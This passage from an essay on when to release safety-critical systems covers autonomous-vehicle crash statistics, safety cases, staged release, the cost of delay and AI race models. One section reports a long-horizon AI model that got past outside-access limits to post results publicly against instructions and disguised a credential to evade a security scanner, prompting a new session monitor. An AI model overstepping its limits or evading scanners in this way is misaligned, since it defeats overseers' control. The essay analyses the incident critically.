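where fᵢ is how often situation i comes up per mile, pᵢ is the chance that the system causes harm in it, and u is the harm from situations that nobody has modelled. Simulation estimates p, provided that the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave realistically. Records of ordinary driving give f. Neither says much about u. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating autonomous vehicles*, argue that no regulatory system can assess how a vehicle will handle human driving tasks in vague or unknown contexts.

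Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but the sample contains only situations in which a person had already failed, so it provides no evidence about new kinds of crash.

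Another approach is to count less serious but more frequent events, such as traffic violations and near misses. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call these leading measures. The school-bus violations were a warning of this kind. But a leading measure is useful only if it rises and falls with actual harm. One popular measure, the number of times a safety driver takes over from the software, tracks harm poorly. A cautious driver makes a good system look worse, and a company can improve its figures by telling drivers to wait longer. The RAND study rates the measure low both for validity and for resistance to manipulation.

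Minor crash rates can also be a poor guide to the risk of severe crashes. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) warn in *RAVE checklist*, a set of recommendations for comparing automated cars with human drivers, that minor and severe crashes often have different causes. For example, a car that brakes too readily might be hit from behind more often and still kill fewer people.

### The safety case

None of these methods is enough alone, so someone has to make a safety case, an argument that the combined results show the system is safe enough to release. The method was formalized in Britain, and engineers now use it for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They are supposed to keep the safety case up to date until the system is retired. Some proposed laws would require AI developers to write safety cases.

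A very small piece of a safety case, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this city, the car will illegally pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses |
| Argument | To obey the law, the car must recognise the bus's signals and stay stopped until they go off, so the tests cover both |
| Evidence | 3,000 encounters in simulation and on a test track, with no violations |
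| Doubt | The tests used version 5.1, and the company plans to release version 5.2, which predicts traffic differently |

By the calculation above, 3,000 clean trials are just enough to support the claim, if they resemble encounters on real streets. But the trials used an earlier version, so they do not support the claim for version 5.2. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater. It does not show that version 5.2 is dangerous, and the company could answer it by repeating the tests on that version.

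The argument in the table leaves out the remote assistant, whose wrong answer led to the January 2026 violation in Austin. Repeating the software tests would not fix this omission. Writing the argument down makes such gaps easier for critics to find.

The same method can help a company decide whether to continue with a project. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case for an example firm, RobotCorp, that is considering an AI agent to write code. Its conclusion is only that the firm could show later that the agent is safe to use, if it builds certain controls and they pass their tests. Managers use the safety case to decide whether to fund the next stage of work, so they can find out that a claim will be impossible to support before they have promised anyone a launch date.

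The main weakness of a safety case is that the company usually writes its own. It chooses the evidence and can stop looking for reasons to doubt the system's safety once it has enough evidence to launch. Waymo says it gets an independent analysis of whether its process is appropriate. This helps, but an outside reviewer still depends on what the company recorded.

Those records may not show which kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider software that watches an automated car and intervenes if its planned move looks unsafe. Suppose the log shows four errors in 50,000 decisions. They might be four needless interventions or four failures to intervene, which are far worse for a pedestrian. An assessor who has only the total must allow for not knowing which they were. Salako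 and Muhammad found that even attempts to use such data cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### What Waymo's record shows

Evidence from actual use is now available for one company, Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, have made a separate comparison using the kind of crash that people normally report to the police (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

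| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Type of crash | Serious injury or death | Reportable to police |
| Waymo's crashes per million miles | 0.01 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers' crashes per million miles | 0.21 | 4.06 |
| Reduction | 95% | 68% |

Both differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo's figures imply about 3 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. Because 3 is a small count, the estimate is uncertain, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number of crashes runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85 percent below the human figure. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate is 32 percent of the human rate, with an interval from 25 to 40 percent.

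These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark, which is the human crash rate used to estimate what would have happened without Waymo. People do not report every crash, while Waymo had to report even very minor ones to NHTSA until the agency raised the threshold in June 2025. For crashes with any injury, Waymo adjusts for this by raising the human rate, based on an estimate that 32 percent of them are never reported to police. It also weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

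Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the automated cars' record. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They kept 159, including doubtful cases, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. This method requires judgment, but it does not rely on an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported.

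The choice of benchmark makes a big difference in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes there is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes multiplies the human rate by only about 1.5, so most of the gap must have another cause, probably geography. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, where driving is easier than in the middle of San Francisco.

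Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is about half the IIHS figure, not 90 percent below it. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes small injuries that nobody would have reported. After removing those, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76 percent below the human rate, though its rate for reportable crashes of all kinds was only 35 percent lower. Waymo's rate is lower in each comparison, but a figure like 90 percent should not be treated as exact.

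Driving skill does not explain all of the reduction in injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. The cars' newer equipment seems to explain little of the reduction, if a study of insurance claims that Waymo made with the insurer Swiss Re is right. In that study, which covered 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models.

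Neither comparison shows that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. There were no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers in those areas would have been in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths and the software never changes, and Waymo's total combines miles from all its software versions. Nobody has measured a lower death rate, though one is likely given how few serious injuries there have been.

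The results also don't show how safe other companies' cars are. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, against Waymo's 64. Judging this record requires knowing how far Cruise's cars drove, which the company did not publish. American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. IIHS president David Harkey said in the same publication that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale."

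The IIHS study is also less independent than it looks. Although it is a separate analysis, most of its data comes from Waymo, including the mileage figures and crash reports, and two of its authors wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo employees. Still, hiding serious crashes would be difficult, since the law requires Waymo to report them and other people usually know that they happened.

### How staged release works

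Waymo could not have produced this record without putting cars on the road. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem that every developer faces. Only large-scale use can settle how safe the system is, but until then the uncertainty undermines the case for large-scale use. Staged release is a way out of this problem because at each step the developer exposes few enough people that even a bad result would do limited harm, and uses what it learns to decide on the next step.

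A rough calculation shows why small steps are easier to justify. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after n miles without a failure, the chance that the next m miles will also be failure-free is about n / (n + m). After 10 million failure-free miles, the chance of driving another million without a failure is 91 percent, but for another 100 million it is only 9 percent. Salako and Muhammad describe a more careful version, called confidence bootstrapping, in which the company expands only as far as a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead allows.

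The safest first step is silent running, in which the software receives real inputs and records what it would have done while people continue to drive or decide cases. This can't hurt anyone, but it also can't show what would have happened if the software had acted. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, engineers have to simulate the rest of the scene. A benefits agency can compare the software's decisions with those of its clerks, but the clerks may be wrong too.

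Next the system acts, with a person ready to take over. This is less safe than it sounds, because people's attention drifts when they watch a machine that rarely makes mistakes. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing the road. The software failed to identify her as a pedestrian, the safety driver was distracted, and neither braked. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) reports that the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver's presence also makes the test results harder to interpret, since a good record may show only that the driver was good at preventing crashes.

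The developer then removes the backup for a small area or a few users. Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In San Francisco, its driverless cars covered 70,000 miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. Each new city is partly a new test because conditions differ, as they do between winter and summer. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in cities Waymo has not yet entered.

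A developer also needs a rule for when to stop. It should choose the rule in advance, because after a crash there will always be some reason to think that this one was special. Suppose human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, as in Waymo's benchmark, and a new company plans a stage of 10 million miles. Drivers would have about two such crashes over that distance. The company could pause after three, or after six:

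| Pause after | Chance of pausing a fleet that is as safe as human drivers | Chance of pausing a fleet that is twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 crashes | 35% | 79% |
| 6 crashes | 2% | 25% |

The strict rule often stops a fleet that is no worse than human drivers, and the lenient one usually lets a dangerous fleet continue. No rule between them avoids both mistakes, because 10 million miles include too few serious crashes. A pause for investigation is much less disruptive than a permanent ban, which is a reason to prefer the strict rule and to stop after a single event if it reveals a danger the safety case left out.

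Finally, the developer has to be able to undo the release by restoring the previous version or switching the system off. This is easy for software that runs on the company's own computers and impossible for a model whose weights are public. Somebody also has to notice the problem, which took Waymo weeks in the school-bus case.

### The model that OpenAI paused

Staged release matters more for general-purpose AI because developers know less about how people will use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI tested the model and then let a limited number of its own staff use it under monitoring.

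The model began doing things that the tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying until it found a way around. In one case, it was told to share some results only inside the company, but it got past the limits on outside access and posted them to a public website, as the published rules of its contest required. In another, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Safeguards that checked one step at a time missed some of these actions because each step looked acceptable.

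OpenAI paused the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later said it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since then.

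This is a good argument for starting small. If OpenAI had gone straight from its tests to a public launch, the same behaviour would have appeared on customers' computers. It is weaker evidence that the repaired model is safe. OpenAI does not say what share of the bad actions the new system caught or how many sessions it monitored, and without the number of sessions nobody can apply the 3 / F calculation to those clean weeks. Replaying old failures also tests only for problems the company already knows about.

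OpenAI could have avoided some of the surprise. Its tests suited models that work for short periods, and it could have foreseen that a model built to work for much longer would need longer tests. Staged release should catch what good testing misses, but a company in a hurry can use it instead of testing.

Keeping the model inside the company also did not contain everything it did. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results from the public website, but other contestants had already seen them and used the method in their own record-breaking entries. This caused no harm because the method was just a better way to train a small language model. If the method had been dangerous, pausing the model would have been too late to stop it from spreading.

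### Did anyone ask the bystanders?

Patients in a drug trial agree to take part, but a pedestrian crossing in front of a test car hasn't agreed and may not know that there is a test. Millar and Heppner think it is inconsistent to accept this for cars but not for medicine. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, they point out, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine widely and test its safety afterwards. Yet for years Tesla has sold cars with driving features that its manual labels "beta", the software industry's word for a product that still needs testing by users.

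Road users already face risks they never agreed to, such as those from learner drivers, which is one argument for allowing trials of automated cars. But learners drive under rules that a legislature made, usually with a supervisor. The comparison therefore gives much more support to trials that a public authority has approved and limited than to a company that decides by itself when its cars are ready.

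Another reply, available only once a machine has a safety record, is that bystanders have no grounds for complaint if it makes them safer. By Waymo's count, its cars have had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had about 93, so a pedestrian in its cities who objected to the cars would be objecting to a lower risk. Nobody could have known this when the trial began, and a new company cannot use Waymo's record to justify its own first driverless mile. It has to rely on its safety case and on keeping the first stage small.

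Millar and Heppner want people to be properly warned that an experiment is going on, but they don't ask for every pedestrian's signed consent, which would end road trials and the chance of finding out which cars save lives. They also want two other protections that doctors already give patients. One is that a trial should not take away safeguards people already have. Uber broke this rule in Arizona. The Volvo that hit Herzberg came with emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid erratic behaviour while it tested its software. The chief research officer of the IIHS at the time thought Herzberg might have lived if the braking system had been left on.

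The other protection is fuller public reporting of harm, so that outsiders can judge whether a trial should continue. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) adds that companies should, in fairness, share their data with the public, because they collect it from the public while testing on public streets. They could all at least publish their mileage, as Waymo does, because outsiders need it to calculate a crash rate from a list of crashes.

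## What does waiting cost?

A small initial release limits the harm from a bad system, but also the benefit from a safe one. While developers gather evidence from a few thousand driverless cars, people do nearly all the other driving and continue to have fatal crashes. Advocates of early release cite those deaths as a reason not to wait. Economists have an argument for delay, which is strongest when a release can't be undone and waiting will bring better information.

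### RAND's estimate

*The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves's 2017 report for RAND, contains the best-known estimate of the harm from waiting. They compared three policies, which would let consumers use automated cars once the cars were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. Nobody knew how the technology would develop, so they examined 500 scenarios. Users of their model can vary how much Americans would drive without automated cars, how quickly ordinary cars get safer, when and how widely automated cars spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them (Kalra and Groves, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, 2017).

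According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), the 10 percent policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years compared with the stricter policies, and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Kalra and Groves found that it saved more lives under nearly all conditions in the short term and under every combination they tried in the long term, in many cases by more than half a million.

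RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and do 80 percent of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulations keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. They reach 80 percent of driving in 30 years instead of 40, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

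The size of this difference is more informative than its direction. All three policies allow only cars that are safer than human drivers, and Kalra and Groves expected the cars to improve faster once they were in wide use. On those assumptions, releasing them earlier will save lives unless something offsets the benefit, such as cheap rides that make people travel more, or early cars that owners cannot upgrade. The scenarios are not forecasts, so a policy that does best in all 500 could still do worse in reality if they share a wrong assumption.

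The 10 percent policy would also be hard to apply. Kalra's earlier work with Paddock implies that proving such a small difference in deaths would take tens of billions of miles of driving, so in practice a company would release a car it believed to be 10 percent safer, and it might be wrong. *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a roundtable, discusses this uncertainty. Koopman had originally wanted cars to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, partly as a margin in case real roads turned out to be harder than the tests.

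Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a start-up developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the report.

### A small model

A simpler model shows which assumptions matter. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year and a new system could replace all of them at once. If the system causes 90 deaths in its first year and improves by 20 percent a year, the total over five years is

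90 + 72 + 57.6 + 46.1 + 36.9 ≈ 303

Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, and an automated system that replaces them would cause 120 in its first year and 5 percent fewer each year after that. Over five years, the system would cause about 543 deaths, compared with 500 for human drivers. It would become safer than human drivers in its fifth year, but its running total would not fall below theirs until the ninth.

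These comparisons are between releasing the system and never releasing it, an option hardly anyone proposes. The usual alternative is to keep testing and release it later, so how fast the system improves without real-world use also matters. The table compares releasing it now with releasing it after two more years of testing, during which people continue to cause 100 deaths a year.

| Deaths in first year if released now | Yearly improvement in use | Yearly improvement in testing | Five-year deaths, release now | Five-year deaths, wait two years |
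|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20% | 10% | 303 | 378 |
| 90 | 20% | 20% | 303 | 341 |
| 120 | 5% | 5% | 543 | 509 |
| 120 | 20% | 5% | 403 | 464 |
| 120 | 20% | 20% | 403 | 387 |

If the system is already safer than human drivers, waiting leads to more deaths even when testing improves it as fast as use would. If it is more dangerous, whether to wait depends on how much of its improvement requires real use. For a system that starts at 120 deaths and improves by 20 percent a year in use, deployment should wait if testing works equally well, but not if testing improves it by only 5 percent.

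### The strongest case for early release

In the small model, the system replaces every human driver at once. Real systems spread slowly, which strengthens the case for early release, because a system drives few miles while it is at its worst. Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about driverless cars, does the arithmetic in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*. If the early cars are 80 times as deadly as human drivers and kill one person per million miles, they would kill 100 people in their first 100 million miles. Much later, when improved cars drive a trillion miles a year in place of people, they would cause 2,000 deaths a year instead of the 12,500 that human drivers would cause. If starting a year earlier brings that stage forward by a year, it saves 10,500 lives. By this arithmetic, the 100 early deaths would be worth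 it if early release brought mass adoption forward by four days.

Templeton does not recommend releasing such a car. The post argues for taking risks that speed up development and avoiding those that money can remove without slowing it down. But Templeton also asks anyone who proposes a delay to justify the deaths that follow from it, which is reasonable.

Almost all of the 10,500 lives depend on the assumption that a year's delay at the start of deployment becomes a year's delay at the end. Without that assumption, a delay does far less harm. Waymo drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2024, and by its own figures it has about 0.2 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Keeping its cars off the city's streets that year would have led to about three more serious-injury crashes. Templeton thinks a technology that starts late is unlikely to catch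 up, but in RAND's example it partly does, since cars that arrive 20 years late reach 80 percent of driving only ten years late.

Another assumption is that fast learning requires wide use. Over its first 50 million driverless miles, a distance Americans drive in less than ten minutes, Waymo's crash rate was far below the human rate. A company can evidently make its cars well over 10 percent safer than human drivers with a small fleet, so the wait for a much safer car may be shorter than Kalra and Groves feared. Templeton's own guess, which also supports this, is that 100,000 miles might make a car fairly competent, but the next step might take a million miles and the one after that 10 million. If each step takes ten times as much driving as the last, a fleet a tenth of the size ends up only one step behind.

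Some faults, such as Waymo's school-bus violations, appear only on the road. This is a good reason to deploy some cars but a weak reason to deploy them everywhere.

Delay also does less harm if the technology is not ready anyway. Reason Foundation's *Recalibrating expectations for the true potential of automated vehicles* describes engineer Eric Paul Dennis's timeline of companies' often outlandish promises about when their driverless cars would arrive. Nobody sold a driverless car to the public in 2020, though American law did not require one to be nearly perfect. A stricter safety rule may not delay a product that engineering problems are already holding back.

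Meanwhile, ordinary driving can get safer. Koopman told the roundtable that automatic emergency braking would probably do much more good than driverless cars in the short term, because carmakers could put it in every new vehicle right away. Streetsblog USA's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) criticises the industry's supporters for putting their hopes of safer roads, and more than $100 billion, into a future technology. In the small model, if deaths caused by human drivers fell by 5 percent a year, the five-year total would be 452 instead of 500, and early release would save correspondingly fewer lives.

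### What if an early disaster causes a backlash?

Kalra warned that a backlash after a single crash could stop the whole industry, "resulting in potentially the greatest loss of life over time." She thought the best policy probably lay between releasing cars that are barely better than average and waiting for near-perfect ones.

The small model can be used to estimate roughly how likely a backlash must be for waiting to save lives. Take the system that starts at 90 deaths a year and improves by 20 percent a year in use or 10 percent in testing. If a disaster in the first year leads the government to ban it for the next four, the five-year total is 490 deaths, compared with 378 if deployment is delayed by two years. If the delay would prevent the backlash, it leads to fewer expected deaths when the chance of a backlash exceeds about 40 percent.

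So far, disasters have hurt the companies responsible more than the technology. Uber stopped all testing after the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Cruise stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Cruise also mishandled data about the incident. Waymo kept expanding through both. Templeton adds that several deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot did not seem to slow Tesla's sales. These few cases do not rule out a much larger backlash after an event such as a faulty update that causes many fatal crashes in one day.

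Waymo's safety record now supports an argument for faster expansion that doesn't depend on its cars getting safer. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares the cars to a medical trial that doctors end early because the treatment works too well to justify keeping anyone on a placebo. The comparison is fair for Waymo's cars on the kinds of road they already use. But when a trial ends early, other patients get the same drug, whereas other companies' cars run on different software, so Waymo's record doesn't justify expanding them faster.

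### Present victims and future beneficiaries

Widen, Koopman's co-author, objects to releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers in the hope that they will improve. At the 2021 roundtable, Widen pointed to a stock-market filing by Aurora, a driverless-vehicle developer, that did not make clear whether the company would wait until it was highly confident that its computer drove more safely than a person. Widen called the hope of later improvement a "losses now, gains later" justification and said that releasing cars on that basis looked a lot like using people on the roads as guinea pigs.

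In the small model, a system that starts at 120 deaths a year and improves by 20 percent a year kills 20 more people than human drivers would in its first year, and 117 fewer over the next four. Releasing it saves lives overall, but the 20 additional people who die in the first year don't benefit from the safer roads that follow. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones.

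Widen's objection does not apply to a car that is safer than human drivers from its first day, unless the car shifts danger onto some group. All three of RAND's policies require cars to be safer than human drivers at release, so the objection is about what happens when nobody can verify that they are. Koopman and Widen note that the 2018 death came much earlier than would be expected from human crash rates.

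Templeton's best reply is that we should judge the risk a company imposes, not pick out the victims afterwards. Society lets teenagers drive, although they are more dangerous than average, because they can't become good drivers any other way. Most people who bear the extra risk will also live to benefit. If the yearly risk of dying on American roads, which is 1 in 8,500, rose by 20 percent for one year, the added risk would be about 1 in 42,500. A 20-year-old would gain far more than that from decades of safer roads, though an 85-year-old might not.

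This reply depends on the system improving. Without that improvement, it would continue to cause 120 deaths a year. If the system can't be withdrawn, the chance of improvement must be above 51 percent for its release to cause fewer expected deaths than human driving over five years. A 17 percent chance is enough if the company will withdraw a system that hasn't improved after one year. But even a favourable gamble is hard to justify when it is unnecessary, and a company can often collect the same miles with a competent safety driver, whom Templeton considers affordable for well-funded firms.

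### The value of keeping a choice open

Withdrawal makes such a difference because it lets people act on what they learn. Economists first studied this problem for wilderness, which a dam or a mine can permanently destroy. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that, even if nobody is averse to risk, uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce a project's net benefit, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the project somewhat.

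*The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) defines option value as the gain from being able to learn about benefits that developing the land now would rule out. One of its examples is a wild relative of corn, found in a part of Mexico that was due for development. Unlike ordinary corn, it grows back every year, and Fisher and Krutilla guessed that a successful hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion annually, a benefit nobody could have counted before the discovery.

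The same reasoning applies to releasing a system. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it is safe, in which case it saves 10 lives in its first year and 100 afterwards. Otherwise it kills 20 people in its first year and 180 afterwards.

| Choice | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw it | 79 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release permanently | 72 |
| Wait a year, learn whether it is safe, and release only if it is | 90 |
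| Release now, learn whether it is safe, and withdraw it after a year if not | 97 |

Waiting for the answer is better than a permanent release, even though a permanent release saves 79 lives on average. The option value is 18 lives, the difference between waiting with and without the chance to learn. If nobody learns anything during the wait, delay only leads to more deaths. If the company can withdraw the system, it should release the system now, at least if the early harm is as limited as it is here.

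Deaths caused by waiting are irreversible too, and the table includes them. But a regulator who waits this year can still approve the system next year, whereas a permanent release removes the option of waiting.

### Adopting a technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a technology like generative AI that could spread through the whole economy. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. For large damages, a sector should adopt the new technology only when

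αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη [ Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ) ]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching, where Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current probability that the new technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then appear, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket is the long-run loss from being stuck, where δ measures the damage, gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

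Waiting helps because each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is disastrous. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that it is, and assume that a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. They also assume that the old technology grows 2 percent a year, that half the sectors could not switch back to it, and that damages would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows 3.8 percent.

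A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when people misuse it, and its rapid growth puts most of the benefit far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of the total. The first uses are an exception. The paper's formula implies that the first sectors should switch after about 9 years with the faster-growing technology and after about 18 with the slower one, but rapid growth still delays the most dangerous uses.

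These figures illustrate the theory and should not guide anyone's schedule. In the theory, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses little at first. That doesn't describe a driverless car that is already much safer than human drivers. When damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead of slowing it. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

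Their treatment of time is open to a reversed version of Widen's objection. With growth of 3.8 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, the new technology's output in 50 years counts for about 90 percent as much as its output today. This makes the loss from delay look small, even though someone who dies next year because a better medical system isn't available gets none of the later output. Present people would bear that loss for the safety of future ones.

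The most important simplification is that information arrives at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. RAND, by contrast, expects cars to improve through driving, and this difference largely explains why the two models lead to such different recommendations.

### Learning from use and learning from time

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting, but cannot scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble than society would like. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best guarantee against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may expand by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. A company that knows of a danger can stay below the cap, so the regulator does not need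 to know everything the company knows.

This supports staged release in theory, but the proof does not establish how high the cap should be. A regulator who sees strong evidence of safety should raise it quickly. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a simpler version of the idea for when a trial is reversible. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited experiment, then uses the results of any experiment to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

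Waiting can also be worthwhile when the technology works well. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) considers an economy that can absorb only so much displacement at a time. Some slower pace is better than instant adoption if the technology's gains are below a threshold. That threshold depends on how much adjustment cost the slower pace avoids per unit of benefit it gives up. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a slower pace leaves time for safety research and new laws to reduce the danger.

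The case for early release is strongest for something like a robotaxi fleet with a good record. The cars replace human drivers, whose crashes kill people every day, some of the cars' faults appear only in traffic, and the company can take them off the road within hours. Delay is easiest to justify for something like publishing the weights of a powerful AI model whose dangers researchers are still testing. The developer could never recall the copies, and during the delay it could still offer many of the model's benefits over the internet. But even then, if nobody can name the test or safeguard that the extra months are for, waiting will probably do more harm than it prevents.

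## Why do organisations release systems before they are safe?

Weighing the harm from release against the harm from waiting only helps if decision-makers know the risks and are willing to act on them. In two thoroughly investigated cases, a test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona and an airliner model that crashed twice, people inside the company had already come across the relevant weaknesses. Both companies went ahead anyway, partly because of competition and deadlines, and partly because of how they treated warnings.

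### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though the model also fits other races with a large reward for finishing first. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

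A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, cutting precautions is a good way to get ahead.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If they all choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth se. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

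se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1, including for two versions of the model in which the teams know more.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra rivals raise the risk of disaster because a team that will probably lose has less reason to keep its own system safe. Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk. In the model with five uninformed teams, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.

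More surprisingly, information about who is ahead makes the race more dangerous. Suppose everyone can see that the leader is ahead by Δ, and let s be the leader's safety level. The second-place team could overtake by choosing a safety level Δ below the leader's, which would make its success worth s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). It stays behind only if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to that level, which is lower when the race is closer. Teams that know nothing can't tell when a race is close, so they can't cut safety in response.

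Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and μ is 4, the risk falls from 4.7 to 4.0 percent as the number of teams rises from two to five. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

In every version, the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions. The teams therefore accept a chance of disaster without changing who wins. An agreement to take full precautions would leave none of them worse off, but each could gain by breaking it.

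### When outsiders bear the harm

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model gives every firm a payoff of 0 after a disaster, which implies that the disaster hurts them all equally. That assumption makes sense for a global catastrophe, but not for a car crash or a benefits program that makes unlawful demands, where most of the harm falls on people outside the organisation.

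A small change to the model allows for this. Let d be the share of the prize that the winner loses if its system causes a disaster, and suppose that losing teams get nothing either way. The result for uninformed teams becomes

s = μ/n − (1 − d)/d

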